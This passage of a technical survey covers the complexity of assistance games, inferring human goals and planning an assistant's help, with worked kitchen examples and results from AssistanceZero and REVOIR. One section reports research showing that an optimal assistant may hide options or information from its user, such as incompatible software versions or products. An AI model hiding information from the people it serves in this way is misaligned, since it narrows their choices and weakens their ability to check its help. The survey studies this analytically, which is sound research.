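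| **Plate** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The robot's literal reading comes from dividing each row by its sum. For the cup, this gives 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.615 for a refill and 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.385 for clearing. The woman anticipates this reading and chooses each action in proportion to the probability the robot would give her real goal after seeing it. Dividing each column by its sum gives her new probabilities. The robot then accounts for her new behaviour by dividing each row by its sum again, and so on.

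| Step | Cup, refill | Cup, clearing | Plate, refill | Plate, clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Robot rescales rows | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| Woman rescales columns | 0.683 | 0.350 | 0.317 | 0.650 |
| Robot rescales rows | 0.661 | 0.339 | 0.328 | 0.672 |
| Woman rescales columns | 0.668 | 0.335 | 0.332 | 0.665 |
| Limit | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

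The limit of a 2-by-2 matrix can be calculated directly from the product of the two numbers on one diagonal divided by the product of the other two. This ratio starts at (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.2) = 4, and rescaling a row or column does not change it. In the limit, every row and column adds up to 1, so the numbers on the first diagonal both equal some a and the other two equal 1 − a. Then a² / (1 − a)² = 4, which gives a = 2/3.

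Larger matrices usually have no such simple formula, but for any square matrix without zeros the rescaling converges to a unique limit, and the error eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round, about nine in this example. The robot can therefore tell from the calculation when it can stop, which it can't do when searching for a reflective oracle.

Endless nesting barely improves the robot's inference here. When the woman acts as if alone and the robot reads her literally, the robot assigns an average probability of 0.549 to her real goal. In the limit, this rises only to 0.556. The gain is much larger if a woman who wants a refill never reaches for the plate. The robot's probability that reaching for the cup means she wants a refill then rises from 2/3 to 4/5, then 6/7, and approaches 1. The average probability it assigns to her real goal rises from 2/3 to 1 in the limit.

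This regress is manageable because the woman and the robot share a goal, the table is finite, and each step is simple arithmetic with no planning over time. They must also start from the same table, much as the players in a repeated game had to share an oracle. An assistance game avoids the regress when a planner chooses the human's and the assistant's policies together.

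## How hard is it to find the best joint plan in an assistance game?

In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant act in a world they can both see, for a reward that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these parts:

- a set S of world states
- a set A^H of actions for the human and a set A^R for the assistant (R for "robot")
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
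- a set Θ of possible goals
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and the goal
- a prior over the starting state and the goal, which both players know
- a discount factor

The human's goal is drawn once from a prior and never changes. At each step both players see the current state, act at the same time, and then see what the other did. A policy gives an action for every history, and the human's policy can also depend on the goal. The planner looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected reward, averaged over the prior. The players must agree on this pair before the human learns her goal.

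### A belief that both players can compute

The assistant has no private information in this game. The human has seen everything it has seen, started from the same prior, and knows the policy that the planner chose for her. She can therefore compute the assistant's belief about her goal exactly, by applying Bayes' rule as the assistant does. This means she does not need a probability distribution over the assistant's possible beliefs, and the assistant does not need to model such a distribution.

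In the kitchen, suppose both players start with a probability of 0.6 that the woman wants a refill and 0.4 that she is clearing the table. Under a joint plan where she reaches for the cup when she wants a refill and for the plate when she is clearing up, a reach for the cup raises the robot's probability of a refill to 1. If the plan has her reach for the cup in either case, it stays at 0.6. Both players can calculate this in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief, and the human's depend only on those and her goal.

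This ends the regress only if both players follow the planner's policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming a person to follow a set policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think the optimal policies might help train people to be better teachers. There may also be several optimal pairs of policies, and the players would then still have to agree on one.

### One planner with very many actions

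The coordinator approach of Nayyar and colleagues fits this game well because the only private information is the goal. A prescription for the human lists one action per goal, and a prescription for the assistant is a single action. The coordinator faces a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each pair of world state and goal, however long the game lasts.

The difficulty moves to the actions. The coordinator has

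|A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R|

actions to choose from at each step. If each player has 5 actions, 4 possible goals give 3,125 coordinator actions and 10 possible goals give 48,828,125.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the POMDP as exponentially easier than the NEXP-hard problem of solving a general Dec-POMDP. This comparison is between two upper bounds. An assistance game is a special kind of Dec-POMDP, so it is no harder than the general case, but the hardness of the general case does not carry over to it. The reduction alone also does not put the game in PSPACE, because a full table of the coordinator's actions is exponentially longer than the description of the game.

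### Calculating the human's reply

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the human's prescriptions from the search. Their method builds up plans for the assistant from the last step backwards. A plan σ consists of a first action a^R and a follow-up plan v(a^H) for each action the human might take. Once σ is fixed, the human's problem is simple. She knows the state and her goal, so for each of her actions she can look up how much the follow-up plan will earn. The value of σ for a human with goal θ in state s is

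α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max Σ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) · α_v(a^H)(s′, θ),

where the maximum is over her actions a^H, the sum is over next states s′, and γ is the discount factor. The planner does this calculation separately for each goal, instead of trying every combination of goals and actions. At each step it then has only |A^R| actions to consider, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

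They tested the method on a cooking game in which the assistant does not know which recipe the human wants. At each step, each player prepares one ingredient or waits. With two ingredients, exact planning took the following times in seconds:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 394.546 | 0.111 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.219 |
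| 6 | out of memory | 0.307 |

With three recipes, the modified method was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. With a third ingredient, the standard method did not finish in two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also adapted an approximate planner that samples possible futures. With four recipes, four ingredients and 30,000 samples, the modified version earned an average of 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for the original.

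In the optimal plans, the human teaches the assistant what she wants through her actions. Suppose a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, while a soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. In the optimal plan, the assistant starts with the meat. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the assistant can infer from it that she doesn't want soup.

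The method requires the human to know the full state and her own goal. She need not be perfectly rational, but her choices must depend on how much reward each action would bring given the assistant's plan, and the planner must know the rule that relates her choices to those rewards. For example, she might choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one.

The proven reduction, a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|, applies to each step of the calculation and does not bound the whole. With five actions per player, the assistant has 5 plans of length one, 15,625 of length two and about 5 × 10²¹ of length three. The planner discards many of these as it goes, but there is no guarantee that few will remain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) therefore describes this kind of planning as still intractable for an assistant that has to compute its strategy while it works.

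### Which complexity class?

Elementary arguments place the exact problem in a complexity class, at least for short horizons. The arguments below do not come from a published paper, so they have had less scrutiny than the theorems above.

A solver can search the coordinator's choices with the same memory-saving method as in the board game if each choice is short enough to store. A prescription takes about |Θ| · log₂|A^H| bits. With ten goals and five actions per player, 26 bits are enough to record which of the 48,828,125 coordinator actions the solver is trying. The running totals of expected reward also need only polynomially many digits. This gives the upper bound: the threshold question is in PSPACE if the horizon is written in unary, although the search may take exponential time.

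The game also has fewer possible beliefs than most POMDPs. A prescription assigns a single action to each goal, so the human's action rules out the goals assigned a different action and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The goal does not affect how the world state changes, so the assistant gets no other evidence about it during the game. From a given starting state, the assistant's belief therefore depends only on which goals remain. There are at most 15 such sets of goals for four goals and 1,023 for ten. The planner can treat the game as a fully observed MDP in which each state consists of the world state, the remaining goals and, if the prior depends on it, the starting state.

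For any fixed number of goals, this MDP is small enough to solve in polynomial time. In general, solving it takes at most exponential time. With discounting, this bound also holds for an infinite horizon, where the threshold question for ordinary POMDPs is undecidable. The argument fails if the human makes random errors, because an unexpected action then makes a goal less likely without ruling it out.

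Adapting the earlier reduction from quantified Boolean formulas gives a matching lower bound. Each clause of the formula is a possible goal, and all goals are equally likely. The assistant sets the "there is" variables, coin flips set the "for every" variables, and both players see every value. After each variable is set, the human may pass or make a claim. A claim ends the game with a reward of 1 if the latest value makes her clause true, and 0 otherwise. The reward is also 0 if she never makes a claim.

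If the formula is true, the assistant can choose values that make every clause true however the coins land. The human claims as soon as her clause becomes true, so the expected reward is 1. If the formula is false, every plan leaves some clause false for some coin outcomes, so the expected reward is below 1. The assistant cannot avoid this by tailoring its choices to her clause, because it acts again only if she has passed every time, and so it must use the same plan for all the remaining clauses. The exact problem with a short horizon is therefore PSPACE-complete, like the corresponding problem for POMDPs.

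This hardness depends on the human's signals. If she has only one action, and so can convey nothing, the assistant's best plan is to maximise the average reward over all goals, which means solving one ordinary MDP. If she can name her goal at the start without losing any reward, the planner solves one ordinary MDP per goal. Both cases can be solved in polynomial time. The hard cases are those in which she can reveal something about her goal but not everything at once.

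### Choosing what each signal means

The formula argument concerns exact planning, and its gap between true and false formulas can be tiny. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved that good approximation is also hard, even in a single round where the human sees her goal and acts, then the assistant sees her action and responds. It is NP-hard to find a pair of policies guaranteed to earn more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible reward.

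Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants one of six items, all equally likely. The robot can bring one of three trays, which hold items {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. She can ring a bell once or twice, and she gets a reward of 1 if the tray contains her item. In the best plan, one ring means the first tray and two rings mean the second, so she always gets her item. A greedy planner starts with the fullest tray, {2, 3, 4, 5}, then adds the tray with the most missing items. Each of the other two trays adds only one, so the greedy plan covers five of the six items.

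This is an instance of maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets from a list so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Any such problem can be written as an assistance game in which the elements are the human's possible goals, the sets are the assistant's actions, and the human has k signals whose only effect is to inform the assistant.

The players can turn any choice of k sets into a plan of equal value. The assistant links one set to each signal, and the human sends the signal for a set that contains her element. Conversely, an assistant that responds to each signal with a fixed action uses at most k sets, and the human is never rewarded for an element outside them. If the assistant randomises, we can quickly calculate a fixed response to each signal that does at least as well against the same human policy. A planner that guaranteed more than 1 − 1/e of the best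 reward would thus guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing this much coverage is NP-hard.

The hard part is deciding which goals should share a signal. The proof does not rely on a long horizon or deeply nested beliefs. If the number of signals is fixed, a planner can try every assignment of responses to signals in polynomial time. The tray example has only nine such assignments.

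In the one-step problem that Liu and Zhang showed to be NP-hard, both agents may have private observations and neither sees the other's action first. Finding the best joint plan in the assistance game is still hard, even though only the human has private information and the assistant sees her action before responding.

### Learning to assist over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that approach the 1 − 1/e share when the players repeat the game for T rounds. The human's goal may change from round to round. The assistant never sees the goal, but sees the reward after each round.

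The first step is to solve the problem for a single planner who controls both players. The planner only has to search over assistant policies, because the human's best reply to each one is easy to find. For each goal, she takes the action that leads to the highest reward. The planner must therefore choose one assistant response for each human action. These choices have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, which means that a new response adds less when the human already has more good options. Submodularity lets the planner solve an easier problem in which responses can be fractional, such as 0.7 of one tray and 0.3 of another, and then round the answer at random to a definite policy. On average, rounding keeps at least 1 − 1/e of the fractional policy's value.

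The actual players have to learn separately. The human runs a version of the planner's algorithm that rarely changes its plan, using her past goals as input, and follows her own half of the result. The assistant runs a separate learning program for each human action and adjusts its responses according to the rewards. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by regret, defined here as (1 − 1/e) times what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight, minus what the players earned. Over T rounds, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

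The players can reduce this to roughly √T if they agree on a code beforehand. Whenever her plan changes, the human plays a prearranged random string of actions as an alert, then spells out the assistant's new policy. With two actions and a million rounds, the alert takes 40 actions, and the chance that her normal behaviour ever happens to match it is at most one in a million. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100, ignoring constants and factors that depend on the number of actions. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. It is an open question whether the players can reach √T without a prior agreement.

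Unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner can achieve a share better than 1 − 1/e with regret that is polynomial in the size of the game and grows more slowly than T. RP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with one-sided error, and researchers generally believe it is smaller than NP.

The guarantees also fail if an adversary can choose each new goal after seeing the history of play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that, with five goals and four signals, such an adversary can hold the players to an average reward of 0.5 when a fixed pair of policies would have earned at least 0.8. Even (1 − 1/e) × 0.8 is slightly more than 0.5, so the regret grows in proportion to T.

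A larger limitation for value learning is that each round is a new one-step game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to assistants with private information and to long tasks with a constant goal, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out to model. The human also has to run an optimisation algorithm and, in the faster version, interrupt her work to transmit policies in code, which a second computer program could do more easily than a person.

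### Private observations on both sides

Everything so far assumes that both players see the whole world state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and gives each player private observations. Finding the best joint plan is then NEXP-hard, even when there is only one possible goal and the assistant has nothing to learn about what the human wants. The two players can still face any two-agent Dec-POMDP, including the tiling interrogation of Bernstein and colleagues, so an algorithm that solves these games would solve all of those problems too.

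The hardness in this argument comes entirely from coordination under private observations. The argument requires both agents to have private observations, because the interrogation works only if neither agent knows the other's question. It therefore does not show that the game is NEXP-hard when only the human has private observations.

Communicating through actions doesn't lower the worst-case complexity. Goldman and Zilberstein show that Dec-POMDPs remain NEXP-complete when agents can inform each other only through actions that affect what the other observes. Sharing all private information would reduce the game to a POMDP, as it does for the rovers, but Emmons and colleagues point out that real communication takes a person time and effort, and the two sides may misunderstand each other.

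They mainly ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever interfere with what she sees. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but given her more information. They find three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

One reason for an assistant to interfere with what the human observes is to pass on what it knows. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package and picks one to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can communicate only by removing entries from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, and every optimal pair of policies for this game involves some interference. If the user knows this policy, the shortened list is more useful to her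 than the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair without interference if the assistant is judged by its whole policy, which the user knows, instead of by its individual actions. An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere at all if the human plays her part of the joint optimum, and neither does one that can freely send messages.

The second reason arises when the human picks what she likes best at the moment, without trying to inform the assistant. Suppose she has to choose between two computers that differ only in a detail she hardly cares about. The assistant could make one of them look like a different type of machine, so that her choice reveals a stronger preference that it needs to know for later decisions. An optimal human could instead use her choice between the two real computers as a code for that preference, but Emmons and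 colleagues consider this implausible. Free communication in both directions removes this reason too.

The third reason is human error. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can give her a full manual with the exact values or a summary that identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that she chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its expected value, so she makes more mistakes when the stakes look small. With the summary, the right setting always has an expected value of 4 to her, and she earns 3.93 on average. With the manual she earns 3.86, because she often chooses wrongly when she sees that the right setting is worth only 1.

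They also simulated a human choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two random attributes. The human saw one attribute of every product, while the assistant saw the other attribute of some products and could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four of the five, which made the choice for her. When she chose more carefully, hiding products also destroyed information she could have used, so the assistant did best to hide fewer. When the assistant had no private observations, hiding products only lowered the reward, and hiding became more useful as the assistant observed more.

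These results describe optimal policies, which an assistant often could not compute in a NEXP-hard game. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that good interfering policies may be hard to find where honest ones are easy to find, or the reverse. In the software example, the assistant may need a lot of computation to work out which versions are compatible, but very little to then decide to hide the others.

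## How hard is it to assist a human whose behaviour is already fixed?

In the one-round game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the hard part is deciding which goals should share a signal. If the robot already knows how the woman uses her bell, that decision has been made, and the robot only needs to find a best response rather than a joint optimum. For each signal, it uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely she is to want each of the six items, then picks the tray with the highest expected reward. With two signals and three trays, this takes a few dozen multiplications.

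Longer tasks are harder because the assistant has to act before it knows what the human wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines the hidden-goal MDP for this situation. The human picks a goal from a finite list and keeps it until the task ends. She and the assistant take turns, both see the state of the world, and the assistant sees everything she does. The assistant also knows how likely each goal is and what her policy is, meaning the probability of each of her actions for every state and goal. Her policy doesn't have to be a good one. The only thing the assistant doesn't know is which goal she picked.

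If the assistant also knew the human's goal, it would face an ordinary MDP, with her behaviour as part of how the world changes. A hidden-goal MDP is therefore a collection of MDPs, one per goal, and the assistant does not know which one it is in. It is also a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden and the goal never changes, so it looks much easier to solve than a general POMDP.

### Goals as clauses

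Fern and colleagues prove that the worst case is just as hard. Deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward within a short horizon is PSPACE-complete. The upper bound holds because every hidden-goal MDP is a POMDP. The lower bound uses nearly the same reduction from quantified Boolean formulas as for general POMDPs, with the human's goal as the hidden clause. The assistant sets the existential variables, and the human sets the universal ones by tossing a coin, whatever her goal is. A bit in the visible state shows whether her clause is true yet, and the assistant succeeds if the bit is on at the end.

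The bit gives the assistant no information it can use. While the bit is off, the human's goal must be one of the clauses that are still false, and the assistant has to try to make all of those true anyway. Once the bit is on, the assistant has already succeeded.

Apart from the choice of goal, the only randomness in this task comes from the human. Fern and colleagues point out that finite-horizon planning is merely NP-complete for POMDPs with deterministic actions. That restriction doesn't make this task easier, because the human's choices are still random.

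They call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones, mainly because her actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to use the information. Someone who wants coffee does not toss a coin to decide whether to walk to the coffee pot. This proof, like the POMDP one, covers only exact planning.

Late information is not enough to make planning hard. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied an assistant that learns nothing about the reward until the human reveals all of it at a random moment. If the chance of this is the same number p at every step, the assistant can find its best behaviour before the revelation by solving an ordinary MDP in which the reward of state s is

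(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)].

Here E[R(s)] is the state's average reward over all possible goals, and E[V*(s)] is the average, over the same goals, of the reward the assistant could collect from that state onwards if it knew the goal. With a finite list of goals, the planner solves one MDP per goal to find V*, then one more to combine them. This works because the assistant's belief stays the same until the revelation, so it can choose its actions from the visible state alone. In the formula task, the assistant also has to remember which clauses are still false, and there may be exponentially many combinations.

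### Help that the human can ignore

Fern and colleagues then looked for a model that excludes unhelpful humans and harmful help. In a helper-action MDP, each of the human's actions has a matching helper action, which the assistant can take just before her turn. For instance, the robot might open a cupboard it expects the woman to open next. If this suits her goal, she accepts the help, which earns a reward of 1. Otherwise she ignores it and carries on at no loss. The model assumes that she can manage well by herself and always accepts help that suits her goal. Fern and colleagues apply it to an assistant that opens doors and to one that offers shortcuts to folders on a computer.

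Finding the exact best policy is still PSPACE-complete. In the proof, the coin tosses come from the environment. The human accepts every value that the assistant suggests for a variable except the last, which she accepts only if her clause is true. In these instances, the best policy is therefore hard to compute but earns at most one unit of reward more than suggesting values at random.

A greedy rule comes close to the optimum in every helper-action MDP where the goal is not too uncertain. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the human has done, each with its original probability. At each step, it offers the help that suits the goals with the largest total probability. It never plans ahead or acts to gain information.

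Each refusal at least halves the total probability of the goals on the list. Suppose this total is W and the assistant offers help with action a, but the human refuses and does b instead. Let x be the total probability of the listed goals that a suits, and let y be the same for b. The rule chose a over b, so y is at most x. Her goal must be one that b suits and a doesn't, since she would have accepted help with a if it suited her goal. The goals still on the list therefore have a total probability of at most y, which is at most x, and also of at most W − x. The smaller of x and W − x is at most W/2, so the new total is too.

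The total starts at 1, so after n refusals it is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Her real goal g is always on the list, which means that its probability P(g) is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and so n is at most log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging over all the goals gives a limit on the expected number of refusals:

Σ P(g) · log₂(1/P(g)).

This is the entropy of the goal distribution, in bits.

Suppose the woman is equally likely to be making any of eight dishes. Four start with something from the fridge and four with something from the pantry. The robot opens the fridge, but she goes to the pantry, which leaves four dishes. Two of these need the kettle and two need the frying pan. The robot offers the kettle, but she takes the pan. One of the two remaining dishes needs eggs and the other needs flour. The robot offers eggs, but she takes flour, so only one dish is left and the robot makes no more errors, however long the recipe is. It has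 made three errors, the most it can make, because log₂ 8 = 3.

The robot does better if it knows how often she cooks each dish. If the dishes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64, the entropy is 2 bits, so the robot makes at most two errors on average. It makes at most one error when she cooks her favourite dish and at most six when she cooks one of the four rarest. A robot that doesn't know her habits can treat all eight dishes as equally likely and make at most three errors. Using a wrong prior raises the bound on the average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed distribution is from the true one. If the robot assigns zero probability to a dish she does cook, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee is lost.

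No other rule can do much better in every case. Fern and colleagues describe a task shaped like a binary tree, with a goal at the end of each branch and an even chance of left or right at every fork. Any assistant is wrong half the time, so with eight goals, and therefore three forks, it makes 1.5 errors on average. Fern and colleagues left open whether the gap between half the logarithm of the number of goals and the full logarithm can be closed.

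The guarantee holds only if errors carry no penalty. In a block-building task in *MindZero* (2026), a helper that infers the goal too late has little left to contribute, but one that commits to a wrong goal too early may incur a large penalty. Fern and colleagues give no comparable guarantee for hidden-goal MDPs in general. The greedy rule also assumes that the woman never makes a mistake. If she takes the flour by accident, the robot removes her real dish from its list.

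### When exact planning gets easier

Some helper-action MDPs have fast exact solutions. If only one action suits each goal in each state, the greedy rule achieves the highest possible expected reward. If the world is also deterministic, an assistant can find the policy with the fewest worst-case errors in polynomial time. It builds a tree of the human's routes to all her goals and computes its rank. A leaf has rank 0, and a branching point takes the highest rank among its branches, plus one if two or more tie for the highest. The rank of the whole tree is the smallest number of errors that any assistant can guarantee.

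The rank may be much lower than the entropy bound. Suppose the woman walks down a corridor past eight rooms and will enter one of them. The robot can predict at each door that she will keep walking. It is wrong only once, when she turns in, and by then it knows her goal. The rank is therefore 1, however many rooms the corridor has. If she instead reaches the eight rooms through three successive two-way forks, the rank is 3.

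People often have several equally good ways to continue. In the door-opening task, up to two directions may lead to equally short routes. When there can be more than one suitable action, up to a fixed limit, minimising the worst-case number of errors in a deterministic world is NP-complete. Minimising the average number is NP-hard, and Fern and colleagues conjecture that it is also in NP.

### What it takes to infer the goal

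All these results take the list of goals as given. The kitchen robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's goal from her actions. Psychologists call this model of an observer Bayesian inverse planning, and Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues analyse its complexity in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*. Finding the most probable explanation of the person's actions takes polynomial time if she has one goal at a time, even if she switches goals or pursues subgoals of a larger one.

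Inferring a person's goals from her actions becomes NP-hard if she may have several goals at once. Blokpoel's thesis (2010) gives the example of a mother who watches her son reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar, and concludes that he is hungry and also wants something sweet. To prove hardness, Blokpoel and colleagues turn a 3-SAT formula into a set of observed actions. Each variable is a goal that the person may or may not have, and each clause is an action that she takes only if her combination of goals makes the clause true. An observer has to find a combination of goals that explains all the actions, which amounts to solving the formula. With 20 possible goals, there are about a million combinations.

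The problem stays hard whether the observer sees few actions or many, even though more evidence might be expected to help. The 2010 proofs show that inference is tractable if the person has only a few goals at once, or if one explanation is much more probable than all others. Those proofs assume that each goal can take only a limited number of values. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, report a fuller analysis from 2013 that makes this assumption explicit. Either condition is enough only if each goal also has few possible values. For example, with three goals and a thousand possible values for each, an observer who tries every combination has to check a billion.

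Finding an approximately most probable explanation in an arbitrary Bayesian network is also intractable, as Blokpoel notes, so approximation doesn't solve the problem in general. But a household assistant may often meet the conditions for tractability, because a person in a kitchen usually pursues only a few goals at once, even though there are many possibilities for each goal.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied that last difficulty in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. An observer can simulate the human's planning with little computation if the human is limited to B steps of search per action. Exact inference over G goals and T actions then takes time proportional to G × B × T. This is only linear in the number of goals, but that number can be very large. In their experiment, people watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word being spelled. Some sets of about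 ten blocks could spell 807 words.

The algorithm suggests a few goals from cues and then removes those that don't fit the person's actions. If the blocks so far spell "ink", it may suggest "pink". If the person then puts a "t" on top of the "p", it drops "pink", because that would be a bad way to spell it. The algorithm was about as accurate as exact inference with a fraction of the computation. It also matched the guesses of 100 participants slightly better than exact inference did, partly because it and the participants were misled by the same cues.

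An assistant might also help without estimating the user's reward. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant this way, to increase the user's empowerment, meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

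### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Most experiments on assistance games have used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Only the human sees the plan. Each player can move, place a block or break one, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and an incorrect one loses 1 point.

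The entropy bound would be useless here even if wrong blocks did no harm. If 10⁴⁰⁰ houses were equally likely, the bound would allow about 1,329 errors, which is more than the number of locations in the grid. But real houses have regular walls and roofs, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest.

Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human, which turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and train the assistant to approximate a best response. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The best of several tuned versions built 7% of the house.

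Laidlaw and colleagues' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action, as Fern and colleagues had done. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict the human's next action and the type of block that belongs at each location. This takes about 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The assistant uses the predictions to search through possible continuations, and the network learns from the results. With the same human model, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well with the search switched off after training, so most of the computation takes place in advance.

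The assistant also needs a realistic human model to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned to build houses as efficiently as possible but predicted real people's actions badly. They finished almost the whole house in five minutes, whereas people took 20 minutes to reach 95%. Three imitated recordings of five people. These predicted individual actions much better, but their errors built up over time, and the best completed only 71% of the house in 20 minutes. The other three combined imitation with planning. Laidlaw and colleagues chose one of these, which predicted people's actions almost as well as pure imitation and completed 91%.

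They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on common ways of training language models. One predicts what the human will do next and does it when confident, like an autocomplete tool. To make the other, they fine-tuned the first to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
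| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

These figures come from games with the simulated human. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

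AssistanceZero shows that a huge number of goals does not by itself prevent useful assistance. This is compatible with PSPACE-hardness because houses are regular, builders reveal their plans as they work, and players can undo mistakes. However, nobody can compute the best response in a game this large, so it is unknown how far the trained assistant falls short of it.

### Deciding when to ask

Fern and colleagues expected short-sighted rules to work well in practice because people's actions usually reveal their goals quickly. In their experiments, looking further ahead improved performance only slightly and took much more computation. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses a game with locked doors to compare two short-sighted rules, the QMDP approximation and a rule that picks a goal at random according to its probability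 and pursues it. When the fastest route to the most likely goal would make another goal unreachable, QMDP, though short-sighted, keeps both within reach, while the random rule may not. In the one problem where the assistant inferred the wrong goals, QMDP failed and the random rule sometimes helped.

An assistant following either rule would never ask a question to learn the answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) designed REVOIR, a method that assistants based on language models can use to decide when to ask such questions. They fix a model of the user, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, but goals and messages are in ordinary language. Existing planners can't handle such goals, so REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead. A language model proposes goals and weights them, simulates the user's answers to a question,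 and estimates how good the assistant's next action would be after each answer. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's time.

In the earlier kitchen example for QMDP, asking was worth 9 and fetching the coffee pot only 6.4. Now suppose the woman can correct a wrong guess and the robot then does the right thing, for a total loss of 2. Since she wants a refill with probability 0.82, fetching the pot is now worth 0.82 × 10 + 0.18 × 8 = 9.64, and the robot should act without asking. REVOIR makes this kind of adjustment too, and when users could easily correct its answers, it often calculated no benefit from asking a question.

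On a set of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences without training. An assistant fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. General-purpose reasoning models asked fewer questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let them reason for longer, even where asking would have helped. Language models simulated the users in these tests, although REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulator. Because REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead, it may undervalue a question that is useful only together with a follow-up.

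## What do level-k and cognitive hierarchy models save, and what do they lose?

An assistant that computes a best response needs a model of the human, and Laidlaw and colleagues built theirs partly from recordings of people. Behavioural economists can build such a model by reasoning alone. They start with a player who doesn't think about anyone else, work out the best response to that player, then the best response to that response, and stop after a few steps.

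In a level-k model, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, usually choosing each action with equal probability. A player at any higher level k believes that everyone else is at level k − 1 and plays the best response. In a cognitive hierarchy model, a level-k player instead believes that the others are spread over all the levels from 0 to k − 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

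f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average level. If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher up. Each player knows the relative sizes of the levels below but overlooks everyone at the same level or above.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

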